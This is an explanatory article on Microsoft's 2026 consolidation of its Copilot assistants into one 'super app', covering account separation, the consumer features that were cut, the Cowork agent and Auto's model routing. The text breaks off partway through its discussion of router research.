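# Microsoft's Copilot super app

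## The May 2026 report and the products it concerned

Microsoft Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its artificial-intelligence assistants, which answer questions, draft documents, write software and carry out longer tasks. Since 2023 the company has used the name for several products that people reach through different apps and with different accounts. In 2026 it began combining them into a single "super app". Microsoft unveiled the app on 25 September 2026, and parts of it have been on general release since 17 November.

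The American business magazine Fortune revealed the plan on 29 May 2026 in an exclusive by its technology correspondent, Sebastian Herrera. *Microsoft is building a super app* (Herrera, 2026) described a single app that would connect four tools: GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant; Copilot chat; Copilot Cowork, which takes on whole tasks; and a new feature, internally named Autopilot, in which an AI system carries out work with many steps by itself. Jacob Andreou, head of Copilot since March, was leading the project under the slogan "Delivering one Copilot". Microsoft planned to launch the app by the end of summer.

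Herrera's information came from two people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously because Microsoft had not yet released the product. Microsoft declined to comment. Herrera quoted no internal document apart from the slogan, so readers in May had to rely on the two sources' accounts.

Herrera listed the four tools and named Andreou as leader without qualification, and was equally definite that people would still be able to open their Copilots outside the new app. The account switch was the least certain item. Herrera wrote that there "may" be a toggle for switching between a personal Copilot and an employer's. Elements of the app "could" come up the following week at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, though the company had no plans to show the app itself. Herrera reported the launch date as the company's plan, and the sources added that the plans "could evolve" and were not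 final. Strictly, that caveat applies to everything in the report, including the four tools, so the report describes Microsoft's intentions as of late May.

Four days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the super app on stage at Build (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft seeks to be AI’s center of gravity again*).

### The separate Copilots

Microsoft had promised once before to unify its AI assistants under one brand, when it announced "Microsoft Copilot" in September 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The announcement covered the assistants for GitHub (its service for storing and sharing code), the Bing search engine, the Edge browser, Windows, and Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook (email) and Teams (meetings and chat). Microsoft described its vision as "one experience that works across your whole life".

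What followed was mostly a renaming. On 15 November 2023 Microsoft gave the name Microsoft Copilot to two chatbots at once: Bing Chat, and Bing Chat Enterprise, a version for companies that more than 160 million Microsoft 365 users could already open at no extra charge. Microsoft 365 Copilot, on general release to enterprise customers since 1 November, kept its own name and stayed a separate product. Two and a half years later, these were the products behind Herrera's report:

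| Product | Who it was for | Account | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot | Individuals | Personal Microsoft account, or a Google or Apple sign-in | Answered questions, drafted text, made images |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Organisations that paid for it | Work or school account | Answered and drafted from the organisation's email, files, meetings and chats |
| GitHub Copilot | Professional software developers | GitHub account | Suggested, wrote and changed program code |
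| Copilot Cowork | Microsoft 365 Copilot customers | Work account | Took a whole task, worked through it and returned a finished result |
| Autopilot | Not yet on offer | None yet | Was to run continuously towards goals set by its user |

The consumer chatbot and Microsoft 365 Copilot could look much alike on screen, but they had access to different information. If a user asked what a supplier had promised the week before, consumer Copilot could use only the public web and whatever the user typed in or uploaded. Microsoft 365 Copilot could search the user's work emails, meetings, chats and documents, and that access was what employers paid for. GitHub Copilot worked with source code, so people who never wrote software had no reason to use it.

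Cowork and Autopilot were much newer. In the transcript of its 29 July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) dated Cowork's general release to June, after Herrera's article appeared. The company first showed the agent behind Autopilot in public in June as well. Half the products on Herrera's list were therefore established and the rest were not yet generally available, so the planned app had to both consolidate old assistants and accommodate new ones.

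The apps' names were also confusing. On a support page about its August 2026 changes, Microsoft grouped users by which app and account they had been using. The Microsoft Copilot app was for personal accounts, while the Microsoft 365 Copilot app accepted both work and personal accounts. Someone with a single personal account could therefore have both apps, each with its own chats. Until the August update, people who used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account but no Microsoft 365 subscription did not get Copilot chat in it.

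Microsoft also uses the Copilot brand for products that Herrera's sources did not describe, such as Dragon Copilot, which it sells to hospitals.

### Models, agents, tenants and licences

A few ideas recur in everything Microsoft has published about the new app.

A model is the trained program at the core of an assistant that takes in text, and often images or sound, and computes a response. Copilot is the product around the model. It sends the model the user's request with instructions, relevant files and a list of tools the model may use, then displays what comes back. Microsoft can therefore swap the model without changing the product's name or appearance. The company entered the field early through a $13 billion partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Herrera counted the long reliance on OpenAI's models, which at times lagged behind rivals on standard tests, among the reasons the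 Copilot brand had struggled. By the July earnings call, Nadella was describing a system in which "every model is substitutable", with models from OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and Microsoft's own MAI family.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, instead of only answering. The user states a goal, and a model chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox or running a short program. The software around the model performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next one. This loop repeats until the task is finished or a person has to decide something. At Build, Nadella described agents that "take actions across files and devices, as well as across the network". Permissions and monitoring take up much of what Microsoft tells business customers because an agent may send an email before anyone reviews it, whereas a chat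 reply has no effect until someone acts on it. Each turn of the loop also uses computing power, which affects what agents cost.

A tenant is an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, holding its users, data and rules. Copilot operates inside an employer's tenant, under the employer's security and compliance settings, only when a person signs in with a work account. Any app that accepts both work and personal accounts has to keep them apart, so the toggle in Herrera's report was a bigger undertaking than the word "toggle" suggests.

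A licence is the right to use a product, and an organisation typically buys one for each user. Microsoft and its investors call each user's paid licence a "paid seat". An employer can license Word and Outlook for all staff but Copilot for only some, so two colleagues in the same tenant may see different features in the same app.

Microsoft seldom releases anything to everyone at once. A feature may begin in private preview with a small group of testers, then go to the Frontier program, through which customers try features early. General availability, when all eligible customers can have it, comes last and may itself happen in stages. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) sent administrators a timetable for a redesign of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Frontier customers already had the new design. Organisations on the standard release schedule had it too, with a switch for going back to the old one.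 Microsoft would remove that switch on 15 July. Organisations on the deferred schedule would start to receive the redesign on 22 August, so at the beginning of August, workers at two companies could both have the current version of the app while only one had the new design. A report that part of Copilot "is out" may apply to only some customers.

### Two teams until March 2026

Microsoft had so many Copilots partly because of how it organised its staff. Until the spring of 2026, consumer Copilot and commercial Copilot belonged to different teams, which, in Herrera's account, made it difficult to have a unified vision for AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, ran the consumer side. He had arrived two years earlier, and Nadella (2024) announced the appointment to employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to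 lead Copilot*.

Microsoft merged the two teams on 17 March 2026. *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, which consists of memos to staff from Nadella and Suleyman, divided the work into four "pillars": the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models. Andreou, as an executive vice president reporting directly to Nadella, took charge of the Copilot experience, covering design, product, growth and engineering for both consumers and businesses. He had previously run product and growth at Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, and before that had been a senior vice president at Snap, the social media company. Suleyman turned to building models, which he said was why he had come to Microsoft.

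The reorganisation made Andreou responsible for what users see, but the super app would also depend on other executives' work. Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna took charge of the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform underneath Copilot, and Suleyman was responsible for the models. All five sat on a new Copilot leadership team, and Andreou kept a secondary reporting line to Suleyman. Neither memo mentions GitHub, whose coding assistant was on Herrera's list ten weeks later.

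Accounts of the motive differ but are compatible. Nadella's memo said that assistants were moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks, and that customers would gain if those tasks could run across apps. He wanted to go from "a collection of great products to a truly integrated system". *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot* (Panda, 2026) cited slower adoption than Microsoft had expected. *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision* (Parker, 2026) pointed to customers who had noticed inconsistencies between different Copilots. The memos don't mention weak adoption, but this is little evidence against it, since Microsoft published them itself and edited Suleyman's for outside readers.

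Herrera's sources said Microsoft had found that customers dislike switching between its Copilot tools, and that it also wanted people to see more value in Copilot. This account is secondhand and came without a survey or figures, but it agrees with what Parker had reported in March, and Microsoft later said much the same itself. When parts of the app went on general release in November, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, told customers that asking, delegating and building had each lived in a different tool for years, and that "you were the glue holding it all together". Microsoft had some reason to exaggerate the problem, since it was launching a product meant to solve it. It seems safe to accept that some customers had this complaint, but how many is unknown.

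The opposite complaint was that Copilot appeared in too many places. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026), Microsoft had spent months pushing Copilot throughout its Office programs, until a revolt over a floating Copilot button forced it to let users hide the button. The article argued that putting consumer and business tools into one app could add to users' fatigue with Copilot. The objection has some force, because a single app spares people the switching but doesn't help those who want less of Copilot, particularly if the existing ways of opening it remain, as Herrera's sources said they would.

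### From Build to December 2026

- 2 June: At Build in San Francisco, Nadella says that Microsoft will unveil a Copilot super app "this summer", combining chat, coding and Autopilot. He also introduces Scout, the agent that Autopilot is to connect to.

- 29 July: On the earnings call Nadella promises to bring the Copilot experiences, "including Code", into one super app "this quarter", meaning by the end of September. The Next Web reported the deadline more loosely as "this year". In the same call he puts paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats at over 30 million.

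- 13 August: Microsoft starts to merge its consumer and enterprise apps, beginning with a small subset of users, as Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, reported. In a notice to administrators of the same day, Microsoft (2026) describes a single app for personal and work accounts, with a simpler name and a new icon.

- 25 September: Microsoft unveils the super app, two days after Nadella, Andreou and Lamanna presented it at the company's headquarters in Redmond. Little of it reaches ordinary users that day. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*, found most of the new features going to early testers, with no timeline for general availability. The app's starting screen, Home, is to reach the Frontier program "in the coming weeks", according to Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot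 Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*. Code, which builds small applications from a description in ordinary language, is to enter the program at the end of the month, and Autopilot is to start in private preview. Code is a new tool that runs on the same technology as GitHub Copilot, as Reuters' *Microsoft revamps Copilot with code generation, agentic AI tools* (2026) explained, so the coding part of the app is not simply the developers' assistant under another roof.

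- 28 October: Nadella tells investors that Copilot is now "one product experience across commercial and consumer", in the words of Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At this point Home is still three weeks from general release.

- 17 November: At Ignite, its conference for business customers, Microsoft makes three parts generally available: Home, where Chat and Cowork come together; Office in Copilot, which puts Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the app; and Copilot Managed Runtime, a hosting service for applications that people make in Copilot. Autopilot begins to reach Frontier customers. Code is to become generally available "in the coming weeks", the same phrase that Microsoft had used for its broad release in September.

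- 4 December: Code opens in preview to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test Windows features early, if they live in the United States or Canada and subscribe to Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro, as Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview*, reported.

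## Joining personal and work accounts in one app

The released app has the account switch that Herrera could describe only as a possibility in May. People can sign in with a personal account, a work or school account, or both, and change between them with a switcher in the navigation pane at the side of the window. In its August notice to administrators, Microsoft wrote that people would "continue" to switch this way, "like today's experience", so it evidently regarded the switcher as an existing part of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. But at least one administrator first saw it that month, shortly before the app was renamed, and described it in Adam Fowler IT's *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access* (2026).

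### How the switch works

Someone with only one account doesn't need to switch. A personal account opens the personal side of the app, and since August people can also sign in to it with their Apple or Google credentials. A work or school account opens the work side. These accounts are in Microsoft Entra ID, the directory where organisations keep their users' identities.

Someone with both accounts can use only one at a time. When the user switches accounts, Copilot completely unloads the current one and reloads the app with the other. Teams opens a second window instead. The administrator at Adam Fowler IT also ran into a few bugs in August and thought the account-switching behaviour might change.

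Because the two sides look so alike, Microsoft added cues to distinguish them. Each type of account has its own background colour. While the work account is active, the word "Work" appears under the user's profile on the web and on computers, but not on phones. The work side also has a green data-protection shield, which Microsoft had introduced earlier, and employers can add a footer with their own branding. The personal side has only its background colour to identify it.

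| | Personal account | Work or school account |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | A separate history, including chats from the old consumer app | A separate history, with Chat and Cowork conversations in one place |
| Files | The person's own OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage | OneDrive under the organisation's security and compliance rules |
| Information within Copilot's reach | Email, calendar and cloud storage that the person connects | The organisation's emails, files, meetings and chats, if the employer pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
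| Features | Free chat, image creation and file uploads within limits; more with a subscription | Chat at no extra cost with a Microsoft 365 licence; more with a Copilot licence |
| Controls | The person's own privacy settings | The employer's security, privacy and compliance settings |

Microsoft's August documents don't separately mention memory, which is what Copilot retains about a user between conversations. Microsoft's general promise that data entered on one side does not flow to the other should cover it. On its support page, Microsoft also directs personal and work users to different privacy documents for questions about personalisation.

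### The August merger

Microsoft moved Windows Insiders first, in mid-August, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The wider move started on 18 August, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps for Work, School and Personal Accounts* (2026) reported. It began with phones and the web, and the Windows and Mac apps were to follow in mid-September. Microsoft also gave the work version a new web address, but on 21 August it revised the schedule for redirecting people there to give customers time to prepare.

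Microsoft kept what was essentially the work app. It began as the Office app, which Microsoft started renaming "Microsoft 365 Copilot" on 15 January 2025, and it became the "Microsoft Copilot app" in August 2026. Little changed for people with work accounts beyond the name and icon, and the app kept its technical identifier, so administrators' existing policies continued to work. Consumers had to move to the updated app. Microsoft transferred them on computers, but they had to download it themselves on phones.

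Users' chats, images and most other content moved with them. If someone had used the consumer app and the Microsoft 365 app with the same personal account, Microsoft merged their chats from both into one history. Chats from work accounts stayed in a separate history.

Copilot Health, a consumer feature, could be missing during the move, and Microsoft planned to transfer its heaviest users later so that the feature would be ready when they arrived.

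GeekWire described the merger as the structural foundation for the super app, which had not yet launched. When Microsoft showed the new design in September, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) described an app with tabs for its various modes.

### What keeps company data apart, and what does not

The app separates personal and work data by treating a personal Microsoft account and a work account as different identities, even when they belong to the same person. Chats and files stay with the account that created them. Microsoft says that data doesn't pass between the two accounts in either direction and that employers cannot see personal activity. The test at Adam Fowler IT examined whether an employer can keep personal accounts out of the app, not whether these claims are true.

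People can still move information across the barrier between accounts themselves. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* warned that the merger makes it easier to type a personal question into a work account or, worse, to paste company material into a personal chat. The question would come under the employer's compliance controls, while the company material would leave the employer's part of Microsoft's cloud. The company may never learn that it left, because employers can't see personal activity.

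An employer that considers this too risky can try to block personal accounts. Many organisations used to do so by blocking the consumer Copilot's web address, but that is no longer enough because personal accounts now also work at the address employees need for the work version. Microsoft's notice instead refers administrators to Tenant Restrictions, a system that controls which organisations' accounts and which personal accounts people can sign in to from a company's devices or network.

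Tenant Restrictions were not designed for Copilot, and the administrator at Adam Fowler IT had to work out how to use them for this purpose. The first step is a rule that blocks the identity system behind all personal Microsoft accounts. The second is making the company's devices obey the rule, for which there were three methods:

- The company can send its traffic through Global Secure Access, a Microsoft network service, which is a large project for a company that doesn't already use it.
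- It can enforce the rule on its own proxy, the server through which its web traffic passes. This also shuts employees out of other personal Microsoft services, such as Hotmail.
- It can set the rule directly on the Windows computers it manages. Microsoft still classed this method as a preview in August, and it does nothing about an employee's own laptop.

When the administrator tried the Windows method, the personal account could no longer sign in, but no message explained why. Applications repeatedly prompted for the password or showed general sign-in errors, and Copilot behaved in much the same way. The block also can't exempt individual employees. When the administrator asked the Copilot in Microsoft's administration centre for help, it recommended a setting that doesn't exist.

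This was one person's test in August, and Microsoft may have improved the error messages since. Still, it shows that limiting personal access takes more work than Microsoft's phrase "admins can continue to limit" implies.

A smaller problem is that organisations that had excluded the old consumer Copilot app from Recall need to exclude the new app as well. Recall is the Windows feature that periodically saves pictures of the screen so that people can search them later.

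### One employee, one company file

Suppose an employee, Dana, has added her personal and work accounts to the Copilot app on her laptop. Her employer pays for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and she wants a summary of a supplier's contract stored in her company's OneDrive.

If the work account is active when Dana asks for the summary, Copilot can use the contract because she has permission to open it. The conversation stays in her work history. If she asks for the summary as a Word document, the app saves it in OneDrive under the company's rules.

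But Dana may have been planning a holiday at lunchtime and left the app on her personal account. Copilot then can't search the company's files, so it won't find the contract. If she notices the background colour, she can switch to her work account, but the app reloads without the personal chat, so she has to make the request again. If she doesn't notice, or is in a hurry, she may upload a copy of the contract or paste in its text. Copilot can summarise it just as well there, so the mistake is easy to miss. The text is then in her personal chat history, and any uploaded copy is probably in her personal OneDrive. Switching back to the work account afterwards doesn't remove either.

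The outcome is different if Dana opens the contract in Word. Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote also let people add several accounts, and if one of those accounts has a Copilot licence, Microsoft may let them use it on files that belong to another. If Dana's employer hasn't bought her a Copilot licence but she pays for Microsoft 365 Premium at home, she could use her own subscription's Copilot on the company's contract. Microsoft introduced this arrangement well before the super app. In its notice to administrators, it said it planned to release the feature worldwide during March 2025.

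The accounts stay separate when Dana uses her personal subscription on the contract in Word, because only the right to use Copilot comes from her personal account. According to Microsoft's guidance on using personal subscriptions at work, the contract remains subject to the company's permissions and compliance policies, and the employer can audit what Copilot does with it. Dana's employer can therefore monitor this use of her subscription, but can't see what she does with it on the personal side of the Copilot app.

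An employer can also forbid the arrangement by turning off an organisation-wide Microsoft policy called "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents". Dana will then either see no Copilot in Word when she opens the contract or get an error message saying that her organisation blocks it. The policy covers Copilot's work on company documents, but it may not stop her from pasting the same text into a personal chat. To prevent that, the employer would need Tenant Restrictions, which would block Dana from signing in to her personal account on the company's laptop at all.

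### What consumers lost

For people who used Copilot at home, the merger removed several features, most of them on 18 August:

- Podcasts were audio discussions that Copilot generated from websites and uploaded documents. Users who wanted to keep theirs had to download them one at a time.
- Group Chat let several people talk with Copilot in one conversation. Early coverage, including a list in Windows Central, had all threads and messages disappearing. Microsoft's support page describes a milder outcome: each group chat becomes a one-to-one conversation that keeps the user's own messages but not the other participants' prompts or images.
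- Deep Research searched the web and assembled long reports. Consumers can still open their old reports, but only subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium get the replacement, Researcher.
- Copilot Labs offered experimental features for people to try.
- Mico was an animated blob that accompanied Copilot's voice mode. Microsoft had introduced it only in October 2025, and Bishop (2026), in *Farewell, Mico*, placed it in a line of discarded Microsoft characters that includes Bob, Clippy and Cortana. Microsoft expected to keep it in some features for education.

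Andreou had given the reason in early July, in a memo to the roughly 11,000 people in his organisation. The Information, which obtained the memo, reported that Microsoft was cutting unwanted features so that Copilot would "earn the right to exist" in customers' eyes. The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race* quoted Andreou as writing that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", with examples including Podcasts and Copilot Labs.

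Lack of interest plausibly explains why Microsoft dropped Podcasts. It explains the end of Deep Research less well, because Microsoft kept a similar tool, Researcher, and reserved it for a more expensive subscription. The cost of producing long research reports for free users may have mattered more, although Microsoft hasn't given that as a reason.

### From companion to work tool

In the autumn of 2025, less than a year before the merger, Suleyman, who then ran the consumer side, described Copilot as a helpful, supportive and "deeply personal" AI. C# Corner's *Microsoft Rolls Out Copilot Fall Release* called this an "AI companion". In his memo, Andreou wanted Copilot to concentrate on "real work" instead. By November 2026 Spataro was describing Copilot's purpose as "to do real work for real people", and Microsoft's *Home* (2026) introduced the app's starting screen as a "starting place for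 work".

Herrera saw the September launch as a retreat. He wrote that Microsoft had spent heavily on both consumer and business AI, and had now "returned to basics" by aiming its most capable technology at business customers. A good deal supports this view. Consumers were moved into what had been the work app, several of the features they lost were social or playful, and consumer Copilot had far fewer users than ChatGPT. The consumer version had also struggled with practical tasks. In an email to engineering leaders that The Information reviewed, Nadella complained that its connections to Gmail and Outlook mostly "don't really work".

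Microsoft describes the super app as a single product for everyone, and Nadella promised it to both consumers and businesses on the July earnings call. GeekWire suggested that this might make sense because many people already use the same AI assistant at home and at work. The business side was also not an obvious success that Microsoft could rely on. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributed the overhaul to leaked internal figures showing that very few commercial customers paid for Copilot or used it regularly.

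Individuals can still chat, create images and upload files for free, though Microsoft warned that some would reach the limits sooner than before. However, Microsoft's page explaining the renaming lists Copilot Chat for personal accounts as available only to the main account holders of paid Microsoft 365 subscriptions. That was the rule in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app before August, and the page is probably out of date, since Microsoft promises free chat on its page about the merger and Herrera reported in September that the super app has a free version.

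Subscribers get higher limits and can use agents and delegate multi-step tasks. They are also getting some of the new features, such as the preview of Code. Individuals, like businesses, will have to pay extra for the most autonomous features based on how much they use them.

Microsoft has therefore stopped trying to make Copilot a companion, but it still wants individual customers. Annie Pearl, corporate vice president of Copilot, told Herrera that the aim was "an all-in-one productivity suite". Such a suite is easiest to sell to people who already pay for Word and Excel at home, and it offers much less to someone who mainly wants a chatbot to talk to.

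## Chat, Cowork and the automatic choice of model

After signing in, users arrive at Home, where they can enter any kind of request in a single box. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's announcements at Ignite and found only 76 ready to use, most of them for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It considered Home and Office in Copilot the features that had really arrived for Microsoft 365 users.

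### From a question to a delegated task

Users can reach both Chat and Cowork from the box. On its product page, Microsoft recommends Chat for quick answers and Cowork for whole tasks that span several steps and apps. For narrow, repeated jobs, it suggests a specialised agent.

Users don't have to choose between Chat and Cowork before they start typing. If a request in Chat looks like a complex task, Auto, the setting that also picks the model, may show a card recommending Cowork. The task moves only if the user agrees, and Copilot then carries over the request and the relevant parts of the conversation.

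Spataro and the Microsoft post introducing Home both describe the choice of mode as a recommendation that the user can accept or ignore. The product page slightly overstates Auto's role by listing the "mode" among the things it picks. The user's consent matters because Cowork can act on their mail and files and charges by use.

Microsoft's posts are also slightly unclear about who has the feature. *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) mentions the card just before stating that "these enhancements to Auto" are available in Frontier. The Home post is probably the better guide, since it says outright that the recommendations are generally available.

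### Where Cowork came from

Cowork began with Microsoft's decision to stop relying on OpenAI alone. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna, now one of the executives responsible for Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he told The Information, as summarised in *AI: Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’* (Parekh, 2026).

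Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* that Microsoft had built the feature in close collaboration with Anthropic, which had launched Claude Cowork in mid-January. Microsoft's shares had fallen by more than 14% since that launch, as investors worried that agents would reduce the need for traditional business software. Copilot Cowork used Anthropic's Claude model and the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork. A harness is the software around a model that lets it use tools and limits what it may do.

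The main difference was that Claude Cowork ran on the user's device, while Copilot Cowork ran in the cloud, inside the customer's tenant. Spataro told Kahn that not working locally was "a feature, not a bug". From the cloud, Copilot Cowork could draw on workplace information through Work IQ and continue a task after the user closed the laptop.

A few customers tested Cowork before it entered the Frontier program on 30 March. It became generally available on 16 June. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) described it as a multi-model product, but the general release then ran only on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Only Frontier customers could use it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The general release got its first OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, in July.

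Microsoft also announced in June that Copilot Cowork was 30–40% cheaper per request than Claude Cowork connected to Microsoft 365. Its staff had compared the two in 125 runs of 12 work requests. Both products used Opus 4.8 throughout, so the difference can't come from choosing cheaper models and isn't evidence that Auto reduces costs. It must come from how each product finds information and uses tools, or from how Microsoft calculated the costs. Microsoft applied its own rates to internal logs for Copilot Cowork, but used public developer prices for Claude Cowork. The comparison is therefore some evidence that Microsoft's engineering reduces costs.

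### A competitive analysis, step by step

Suppose Dana's manager wants a comparison of four competing firms before a meeting on Thursday. Dana opens Home and asks for the firms' current prices, their main product launches this year and anything her sales team has heard about them. She wants a two-page brief and five slides.

Chat could look up what one competitor charges for Dana, but her full request involves several lines of research and two files, so Copilot may recommend Cowork. If she accepts, Cowork draws up a plan: research each firm, search the company's own emails and documents, compare the results, write the brief and build the slides. It then chooses the apps it needs and the relevant "skills", saved instructions for particular kinds of work. If her employer has installed plugins, Cowork can also use other business systems, such as the sales database.

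If Dana's employer is in the Frontier program and she has left Auto on, Cowork can divide the research among subagents, which are agents that each handle one part of a larger task. Four subagents could work at the same time, one on each competitor, and Cowork would combine their findings. Microsoft uses a competitive analysis as its example of this method, but it hasn't described in detail how Cowork divides the work or reconciles the results.

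The subagents may also run on different models. In June, *(Co)work in Progress*, a Microsoft employee's release log, gave the rule of thumb that Auto would use Anthropic's models for visual work such as PowerPoint and OpenAI's for in-depth research with citations (ilyagrebnov, 2026). By that rule, Auto would use OpenAI's models to research Dana's competitors and one of Anthropic's to make her slides. Microsoft has added many models since, so the division may have changed.

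Working in parallel mainly saves time. If, hypothetically, each competitor takes six minutes to research, one agent needs 24 minutes to cover all four, while four subagents need about six, plus the time to combine their work. Working in parallel hardly reduces computation, because the subagents still have to read every source, and combining the results adds a little more.

Combining the subagents' results could also introduce errors. One subagent might report a competitor's list price and another a discounted price, and a table of the two would still look sensible. A single agent can make the same mistake, but it has at least collected all four sets of figures itself.

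Cowork saves the brief and slides to OneDrive as Word and PowerPoint files. If Dana has also asked it to email them to her manager, it waits for her approval before sending. This lets her stop an email she doesn't want sent, but the approval step doesn't check the prices, so she still has to do that herself.

Dana could have Cowork repeat this analysis every month, or set a task to start when a matching email or Teams message arrives. Cowork can also use websites in the Edge browser, for example to download an invoice from a supplier's portal. This browser work runs on the user's computer, which has to stay awake until the task is done.

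### What Auto weighs

Every request can go to a large model that works on it for a long time or to a small one that answers quickly. Auto chooses which model to use and how much reasoning effort to apply. With more effort, the model does more computation before it answers, which tends to help with hard problems but takes longer and costs more. According to Spataro, Auto balances quality, speed and cost.

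Computer scientists call this problem routing, and the software that makes the choice a router. In general terms, a router estimates three things for each available combination of model and effort, and picks the combination with the highest score:

score = Q − λC − μT

Q is the expected quality of the result, C the expected cost and T the expected delay. The weights λ and μ set how much quality the operator will give up to save a unit of money or time. Many routers directly optimise the same rule without the delay term, according to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026).

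The numbers in the following example are invented. Quality is the chance of a satisfactory result, and the score falls by 0.01 for every US cent and by 0.002 for every second.

| Request | Option | Quality | Cost | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the date of a meeting | Small model, light effort | 0.95 | 1 cent | 3 seconds | 0.93 |
| Find the date of a meeting | Large model, high effort | 0.97 | 15 cents | 40 seconds | 0.74 |
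| Compare four competitors | Small model, light effort | 0.40 | 2 cents | 5 seconds | 0.37 |
| Compare four competitors | Large model, high effort | 0.85 | 20 cents | 60 seconds | 0.53 |

The router sends the first request to the small model and the second to the large one, as most people would want. But the second choice could easily change. If the operator doubles the weight on cost, the large model's score drops to 0.33 and the small model's only to 0.35, so the router picks the small model. It also picks the small model if the weights stay the same but it overestimates that model's chance of success as 0.60. In either case, Dana would get the answer more likely to be wrong, even though the router had followed its rule correctly.

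Microsoft has explained part of how Auto works. The newest version, in Cowork, uses a separate model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1 to set the effort at every step. A decision model receives a question with a fixed list of possible answers and gives each answer a probability, instead of writing text. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026) described the main design problems when Microsoft introduced the first version in October. One was speed, since a delay of 100 milliseconds at each of 20 successive decisions adds two seconds to a task. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

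Version 1.1 followed in November. Microsoft (2026) reported that it was more than twice as fast as the first version and averaged 78.8% accuracy on 102 benchmarks containing over 385,000 questions it hadn't seen in training. It costs developers $0.042 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). Making 500 decisions on 2,000 tokens each would cost about four cents, so developers can afford to use the model at every step. Microsoft built the first version on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and version 1.1 on Google's Gemma.

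The 78.8% covers many kinds of decision, from sorting documents to judging other models' answers, so it doesn't measure how often Auto picks the right effort for a Cowork task. Microsoft hasn't published that rate. It also hasn't confirmed that Auto uses a formula of this kind, or published the weights Auto gives to quality, speed and cost.

The weights matter to customers partly because of who pays. Cowork's charges depend on the models it uses, so a cheaper model lowers the employer's bill. Chat has a fixed fee, so a cheaper model saves Microsoft money. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has set Auto to favour itself, but customers have no published figures to check this against.

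### How well routers work

Research on other routers gives some idea of what to expect from Auto. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculated that a perfect router, which always chose the best model for each request, could match the quality of the best single model while cutting costs by an average of 85%. If cost didn't matter, such a router would make 54% fewer errors than that model.

Real routers have to predict when a question needs a strong model and when a weak one will do. RouteLLM, an influential early system, learned to do this from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Its developers advertised that it cut costs by more than half. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviewed the figures behind this claim and found that they varied a lot with the test. Costs fell by a factor of 3.66 on conversation, but only 1.49 on school mathematics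 and 1.41 on a broad exam of knowledge. The router kept about 95% of the strong model's score on conversation and 87% on mathematics.

Until recently it was hard to compare such results, because each team tested its router on its own models and questions. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard to make comparison easier. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested ten routing methods on a shared collection of 33 models and 21 datasets, using 13 leading models to study the trade-off between performance and cost. Several recent methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did no better than sending every question to the best single model, and they didn't reliably cut costs without losing accuracy.

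Wang and colleagues reported an even less favorable result in October 2026, in a study that included a Microsoft product. They tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and office work. They compared each router with one that chose at random between a cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and an expensive one, Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that both routers cost the same on average.

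No commercial router beat the random one. Microsoft's router for developers on Azure was 8.4 percentage points less accurate in its "balanced" setting and 2.2 points less accurate in its "quality" setting. The researchers work at Fastino Labs and designed their own router, which might have given them a reason to find fault with the others, but theirs didn't beat random choice either. They concluded that once a company has picked two good models, a router can add little.

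#### Hard requests and weak models

The two kinds of routing mistake are not equally serious. As *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) points out, a strong model on an easy request only wastes money and time, while a weak model on a hard request may give a wrong answer. How often routers make the second mistake depends heavily on their design:

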